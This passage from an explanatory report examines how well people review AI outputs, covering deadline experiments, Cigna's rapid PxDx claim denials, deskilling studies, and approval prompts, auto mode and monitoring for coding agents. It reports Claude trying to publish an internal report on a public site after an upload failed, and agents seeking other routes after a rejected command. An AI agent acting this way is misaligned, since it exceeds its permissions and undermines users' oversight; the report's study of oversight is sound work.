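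A second measure did show an effect of the deadline. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, the experts' average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. As in Swaroop's experiment, hurrying increased errors less when people had AI help. The experts' average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI.

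Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a 10-second countdown imperfectly reproduces the time pressure of a full queue. A pathologist with 80 slides left has to keep working for hours, but she can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on the others, which the countdown doesn't allow.

Earlier results are also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which they relied on it less. Yet some researchers treat it as established that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools, and tests it on programmers with either one hour or four hours to build a web application, 20 in each group. The measure should give the group with less time higher scores. This test is reasonable if time pressure always increases reliance, but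 Cao's results suggest that time pressure doesn't always have that effect.

The deadline experiments had more consistent results for speed than for reliance on AI. People given less time worked faster, and those without AI made more mistakes. The share of extra errors that comes from following the AI depends on whether people see its answer before forming their own.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

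The best-known account of very fast review concerns Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment with a list of conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. Like the Michigan and Australian systems, it applies fixed rules. When a claim didn't match the list, the software flagged it for denial and a company doctor signed off. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one doctor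 said it took about 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

Doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, and would spend 20,000 hours at four minutes each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, according to an internal scorecard. If she had spent 40 seven-hour days on nothing else, she would have had about eight seconds for each claim.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of the denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

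Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not stop anyone from receiving care. A spokesperson told Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with ProPublica's description (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*).

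Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". Cigna (2025) denies in its court answer that it broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits using PxDx both to ease payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments and to decide whether some services were medically necessary. The second use goes beyond Cigna's public explanation, which was about faster payment.

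In March 2025 the judge dismissed all six patients' claims for denied benefits but let them amend the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three of the six also lacked standing to sue over PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The other three could continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary.

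By late August 2026, two patients remained in the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to extend the patients' deadline for requesting class-action status to 29 October 2026. The trial was then scheduled for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. When the stipulation was filed, neither the 1.2-second figure nor the legality of the reviews had gone to trial.

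People sometimes cite figures for reversed denials from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth as if they applied to the Cigna case. That lawsuit concerns a different tool, so its figures are not evidence about PxDx. The two cases are easy to confuse because the former executive who led the development of PxDx told ProPublica that he had earlier built a similar bulk-denial system at UnitedHealthcare.

ProPublica's documents don't give an error rate for the denials either. Some, perhaps most, may have been correct under the patients' plans. But a doctor who doesn't see the patient's record can catch errors only by luck. If the reporting is accurate, the signature on van Terheyden's letter added only a doctor's name to the software's output.

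Cigna's doctors also had short target times for other reviews. A 2024 ProPublica report, republished by the US physicians' organisation PNHP, describes internal dashboards that allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to cover an expensive treatment. At that pace, a doctor gets through 105 cases in a seven-hour day. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues saying they could not do these cases well in four minutes. These doctors were opening the files, and their situation is closer to that of most reviewers than signing off a case every 1.2 seconds.

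### Loss of practice

A smaller caseload does not help a reviewer who has forgotten how to judge a case without the AI. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that an experienced operator who only monitors an automated process may become an inexperienced one. This loss of skill would gradually lower a reviewer's sensitivity, and she might not notice because the AI's suggestions would keep her results looking good.

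The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the live video. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. As Sánchez reports, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

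Something other than lost skill could explain the drop in adenoma detection. The researchers used existing records and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, general trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes. If the patients examined without AI in the second period were healthier, equally skilled doctors would have found fewer adenomas. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment on AI in bowel cancer screening, also advises caution about the result.

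A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

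| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The trial was planned in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it stronger than the Polish study in some respects, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors didn't find more polyps with the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors gained practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations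 in the last phase.

The two studies make deskilling plausible but do not prove it, even in the procedure where researchers have examined it most closely. Neither is strictly a study of reviewers. A doctor using this software still searches the bowel herself, while a claims handler who approves labels all day may hardly practise deciding claims. The claims handler could therefore lose more skill than the doctor, or she could lose less, because reading an invoice is easier to relearn than spotting a flat growth on a moving image.

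### Savings come from shorter reviews

Organisations often introduce AI to save staff time, but checking every output thoroughly uses up much of that saving. Spending less time on each case makes review cheaper, but can raise the cost of each error prevented. In the table of caseloads, going from 50 claims a day to 250 reduces the cost of review by 80%. However, the number of errors prevented per 10,000 claims, compared with direct use, falls from 205 to five, and the cost of preventing each one rises from about £171 to £1,400.

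Cigna's planning documents show how the time spent on a review can determine whether a denial saves money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was less trouble to pay for cheap tests. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, and estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, so a $200 review of each claim would have cost more than the denials saved. The plan made financial sense only if reviews were quick, and Cigna added the test to the list.

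The insurer also doesn't bear all the consequences of a wrongful denial. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Unless the patient appeals, a wrongful denial appears in the company's accounts as a saving. Managers who compare the cost of longer reviews with the errors that show up in those accounts will therefore choose reviews that are too short from the patients' point of view.

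Reviewers' own incentives can also favor speed over careful review. ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor can raise that number by working faster, even if she catches fewer errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment on bonuses that involves a similar conflict. Participants identify distorted images under time pressure with help from an AI. They can accept its answer immediately or go to a second screen and choose among 16 answers, which leaves them less time for other images.

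An organisation that can't afford thorough review of every output could review fewer of them. Rushing through 10,000 claims at 250 a day costs the insurer £7,000. For the same money, handlers could spend 8.4 minutes on each of 2,000 claims, and the insurer could use the other 8,000 labels without review. Even if it picked the 2,000 at random, they would contain about 100 wrong labels. The handlers would correct 60 of these and change 19 correct labels to wrong ones, leaving 459 errors across all 10,000 claims, compared with 495 under the rushed review. The insurer would then have to admit that no person had looked at most of its claims.

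## Asking people to approve what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works towards a goal by calling other tools. It might open files, run commands or send messages, and it uses each result to choose the next step. The insurer's claims service gives the handler one output to review for each claim, whereas an agent produces many outputs during a single task. If every step needs approval, a user can face more decisions in an afternoon than a handler gets from a full queue. Most of the evidence comes from programming, the one field where agents are already common, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

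### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt stops the agent until the user approves or rejects its next action. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent is about to run the command "npm test". The user sees the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and a question about whether to proceed. She can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, hand later decisions to an automated check, or reject it. If she approves, the agent runs the command and uses the result to plan its next step.

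Rejecting an agent's command stops only that command, and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

Users can also permit more than they see when they approve a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation command but runs whatever code the file contains. The prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files. Missing or poorly informed user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 incident reports that the paper analyses. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that gave too little information (a few reports involve both).

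*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. File edits often come with a preview of the changes, but commands usually don't. A developer asked to approve "python3 setup.py" has to open the file to see what it does.

### Standing permissions

A user who chooses to stop further prompts gives the agent standing permission to run certain commands without the user reviewing them first. Some standing permissions are broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written.

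Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. The company puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules for languages such as Python, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that rules forbidding a tool still apply in such sessions, but only if a user has written them.

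Permissions can be hard to take back. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. After giving Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent, access to a folder, they found no way to withdraw that access within the app, and old sessions kept it when reopened. ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings. They conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or little control.

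### The 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. The company reads the 97% as a sign that many people click through out of habit. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, though, because most commands are probably safe. Users' preferences could also explain why they reject plans more often. A user may reject a sound plan because she would rather do the job another way, but she seldom has a preference about how to run the tests.

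Anthropic therefore tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. An automated check then judged the same commands.

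| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone, because the testers blocked just 5% of the commands that the check let through. (Anthropic gives the totals and the 806 commands on which the testers and the check disagreed. The other counts follow by subtraction.)

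Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Researchers call this kind of decline approval fatigue, in which people give each request less attention as requests pile up. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have skipped reading the prompts, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment. Approval records alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

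The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and the post doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to plant it. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. The check reviews the actions the agent proposes, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

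### How far the result supports the change

Anthropic claims that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The experiment supports this claim better than it supports the broader idea that people can't review an agent's actions. It had over 1,000 testers and found a gap of 75 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The doubts are about whether the testers resemble users and what Anthropic left out.

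The testers were not working on their own projects. A developer in her own codebase should be more likely to spot a bad command, because she could lose her own work and she knows which files matter and which commands make sense. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline.

The post also gives no false override rate, so it is unclear how many safe commands the check blocks. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous. The check would block about nine of them, while the testers would block one or two. If the check also blocked 1% of the safe commands, it would raise about 100 false alarms. That might be acceptable, because an agent can often find another way to do the job. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (packages of finished code changes), so false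 alarms probably don't stop much work. But those teams chose to adopt auto mode and may have been more productive anyway.

The company's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

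These are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ between modes even when the harm is the same. For example, if each mode had the same number of sessions and 24 seriously harmful ones, but the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. In manual sessions, standing permissions also let some commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm may have come from actions that nobody approved individually.

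Anthropic sells the agent and has a commercial interest in customers letting it run for hours. The company commissioned outside firms to attack auto mode, but those tests included no human reviewers, so the evidence that the check outperforms human reviewers comes from the testers and the flagged sessions.

The post ends by advising users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves, even though the company has just reported a catch rate of 13.6%. The advice makes sense if people review far more carefully when they get few such requests and have been told the change is risky than when they are answering their fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

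### Evidence from outside the company

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest independent test is by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The study had 113 US adults who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

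One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had already sorted the actions, and participants decided only on the ten it had referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. A third group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Time per person |
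|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. This is probably partly because 7 of Yan's 18 prompts were for excessive actions, while Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per session, and people are less likely to object when errors are rare. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and 18 prompts are too few to tire people much. The two studies measure slightly different things, too, because some of Yan's participants may have been glad of a $12 travel insurance policy they hadn't asked for, while hardly anyone wants a destructive command.

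In the second group, the model referred every excessive action to a person, and participants still approved 46% of these actions. An automated check that catches every excessive action can therefore fail to prevent harm if the person making the final decision approves the action.

The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules rather than deciding in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control. The simulation put none of their own money or data at risk, and Yan warns that the results may not carry over to real decisions.

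Surveys suggest that developers, like testers, approve some actions without much thought. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading files that contain passwords. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest.

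Developers who knew about the risks were less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts.

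In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

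Anthropic treats inattentive approval as a reason to take most of these decisions away from people. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame it on how companies design and deploy agents. They argue that prolonged use of agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them.

They argue that someone needs to watch while the agent works, because agents can take damaging or irreversible steps that no developer could list in advance, and a check of the final output misses some of them. But the user who is supposed to watch also has her own work to do. To judge a step properly, she would have to follow the agent's plan, its reasoning, the tools it chose and their results, all of which arrive faster than she can read. She therefore relies on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. She also loses practice at the underlying work,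 as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train later agents. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and later users will have even less reason to look closely. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened in any product.

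The evidence that people approve steps inattentively is stronger than the evidence that doing so erodes their skill. The paper bases its claim about loss of skill on the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study included people who approve an agent's actions, and the later Norwegian trial found no clear decline among doctors. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so a break might reverse it. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and test them without the agent.

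Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan that is already running. They also disagree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but users rarely study them in detail, and a wrong explanation can make a wrong action more convincing.

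The paper recommends that developers require explicit verification before consequential steps, and that they let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. It also recommends that employers provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without an agent. It is a position paper, so it doesn't test how well these measures work with agents.

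### Reviewing plans and results instead of steps

An alternative view is that people should review an agent's plans and results but not its individual steps. Showing them a finished unit of work moves towards this. With plan-level approval, the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts, so the user makes one decision about the plan instead of dozens about individual steps. Users are better equipped to make this decision because they are surer of what they want than of what a shell command will do. Wang and colleagues name Devin, a programming agent, as a product that works this way.

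Developers' reasons for intervening also support asking people to approve plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. A good plan can reveal both problems before any work begins. Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

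Plan approval is weak because the agent may depart from the plan. Anthropic describes an incident inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report internally would not have agreed to this, but she could not have foreseen it from the plan. If her only safeguard had been checking the result, she would have found out after the report was public.

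Reviewing results can also miss harm, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Reviewers may have too much to read, and 69% of the developers in Wu's survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. Even so, a final human review can prevent harm. In a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer rejected malicious code.

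A compromise is to put a few checkpoints inside the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmation to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show how many errors they would catch.

### What experienced users do

Users approve each step less often as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and published the results in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions the share was over 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work for longer and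 stepping in when something looks unusual.

The extra interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, interrupting is her only way to stop it. The figures also compare people at different stages, and those who dislike working with agents may give up long before their 750th session. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) acknowledges that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste.

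Watching also works only if the user can act in time. She can redirect an agent that is writing the wrong function, but she is unlikely to interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Many developers partly allow for this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

Tools can help by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its mistakes can't affect anything else, and asking for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this cuts prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A developer who used to get 100 prompts a day would then get 16, and would be more likely to open "setup.py" before letting it run.

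## Designing and testing the review step

A deployer can change what reviewers see and when they see it, add another reviewer, or train its staff. All of these take time, and several have failed in trials, so the deployer has to test whether its own version works.

### Making the reviewer answer first

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they rely on the AI, comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) mentions checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and asking a doctor for an alternative hypothesis before she accepts a diagnosis.

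In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. The analysis covers 199 people recruited online.

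The researchers tested three forcing designs. Participants either chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it to appear, or had to click a button to see it. In the comparison conditions, they worked without AI or with the suggestion and an explanation on the screen from the start. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for cases where the AI was right are derived from the other two columns.

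| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people also rejected a few more good suggestions, which were three times as common as bad ones. If the same rates held for an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, people would answer about 69% of questions correctly without forcing and 65% with it. These estimates rely on rounded averages, but they show how a design that reduces over-reliance can still increase total errors.

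A 30-second wait on each claim would add 50 minutes a day for a handler with 100 claims. Answering first can take even longer, because she has to decide every claim as if she had no AI, which removes much of the time the AI saves. In Swaroop's experiments with alien patients, answering first added three seconds per case without the clocks and 14 with them. Participants often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

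Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. The designs did especially badly with people low in "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys thinking hard. But *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that this trait had no significant effect on dermatologists' reliance, perhaps because their AI gave only a label, with no explanation to think about.

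People can also commit to a right answer and then abandon it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted images before seeing the AI's feedback. After they saw it, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points where the AI was wrong.

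Schlicker's experiment was small, but its null result and the psychiatric study give reason to doubt that professionals will benefit as Buçinca's participants did. Those participants could check the AI's suggestion against a photograph of the plate. Schlicker's participants seem to have trusted the AI more than their own hearing, and recording a judgement doesn't make someone more confident in it. An insurer could reasonably try cognitive forcing, but it would have to measure the effect on its own handlers.

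### Explanations and opposing arguments

An explanation should help a reviewer find the flaw in a wrong output, but it can also make the output more convincing. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues later ran five studies with 731 people. As *AI Watchdog* summarises them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

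This suggests that the claims handler's screen should show evidence she can check quickly. An explanation such as "the stain looks old" saves her no work, because she still has to judge the photograph herself. If the screen quotes the exclusion for slow leaks beside the plumber's invoice, she can see the contradiction in a few seconds. *AI Watchdog* also cites work in which people could verify an AI's data analysis better when the software broke it into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

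Another approach is to show reviewers arguments against the AI's answer as well as for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, in which people judged difficult questions with AI help. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, for example that the AI is probably right. The 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned a language model that had been right on three of the four, and could then change their answer. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

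Participants who read both arguments reached 73% accuracy and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. The arguments did help when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, so the finding needs repeating. This method would be slow for routine claims, since participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time. They hired 106 freelancers, showed them GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and asked for about 20 minutes of online research on each. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. One group also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, for checking its answer. This group was right on 73% of questions and the group without the list on 74%, which was not a significant difference.

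Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. They may have taken support for any detail in its explanation as support for its conclusion. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Twenty minutes a question adds up to 16 hours per person, and giving reviewers more time won't necessarily help if they spend it looking for reasons to agree.

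### Showing where to look harder

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence could help them decide which outputs need more attention. But the 8% in Buçinca's table includes people who saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, so the display can't have helped much there. If the model is overconfident, reviewers would also focus on the wrong cases.

Qazi and colleagues tested giving physicians a second opinion on the AI's confidence. They had already shown that errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations lowered the scores of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, 72 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive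 the recommendations with or without a behavioural nudge, a cue that steers attention but leaves people free to choose.

The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, below that, a rating of its recommendation for the case, given as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average confidence of three language models, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 according to the trial's registered plan. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant all three models gave 100%.

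Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is stronger evidence of a benefit for physicians than there is for cognitive forcing, although the true benefit could be small. The nudge, a traffic light, is quick to read and, unlike answering first, lets a reviewer save her effort for doubtful cases.

The trial does not show which part of the nudge worked. Its score combines results for sound and faulty recommendations and also counts the evidence and next steps that physicians listed, so it cannot show how often they caught faulty recommendations.

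The traffic light may also work less well outside the trial. The researchers introduced the errors on purpose, and other models may detect such errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes by itself. If all three models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong diagnosis, giving the physician another reason to accept it. An insurer that copied the idea would need to know how often its own green labels are wrong.

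### A second reader

A second person can catch what the first one missed. Suppose two handlers each catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct labels, and their mistakes are independent. The claims service is wrong 5% of the time. The result depends on what the insurer does when the handlers disagree:

| Per 10,000 claims | Wrong labels missed | Correct labels spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
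| One handler | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Two handlers, either can override | 180 | 189 | 369 |
| Two handlers, both must object | 420 | 1 | 421 |
| Two handlers, a senior colleague settles disagreements | 204 | 20 | 224 |

The last row assumes that the senior colleague is right 90% of the time. She would read only about 430 claims, because the handlers agree on the rest. At four minutes a claim and £25 an hour, this arrangement costs about £17,400 more than a single handler and prevents 171 more errors, or roughly £100 per additional error prevented. Letting either handler override the label prevents only 26 more errors than a single handler, because two handlers change twice as many correct labels to incorrect ones.

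These are best-case figures because real reviewers' mistakes overlap. A blurred photograph is hard for both handlers to read, and if both see "refuse" before they open the file, the label can mislead them in the same way. In Anthropic's planted-command test, people did even worse than usual on the dangerous commands that the automated check had let through. To keep the two reviews as independent as possible, the insurer should hide the label and the first handler's decision from the second handler.

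The AI can also be the second reader. The handler decides the claim first, and the software alerts her only if its answer differs from hers. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of collapsed lungs, found that emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases. It also warns that junior doctors, who benefit most from correct alerts, may also be harmed most by wrong ones. This arrangement keeps handlers in practice but, like answering first, saves them little time.

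### Training

Courses about AI's weaknesses don't prevent automation bias on their own, since physicians in both of Qazi's trials had completed one. Buçinca and colleagues report that studies of clinical work without AI also suggest that methods applied at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than education does.

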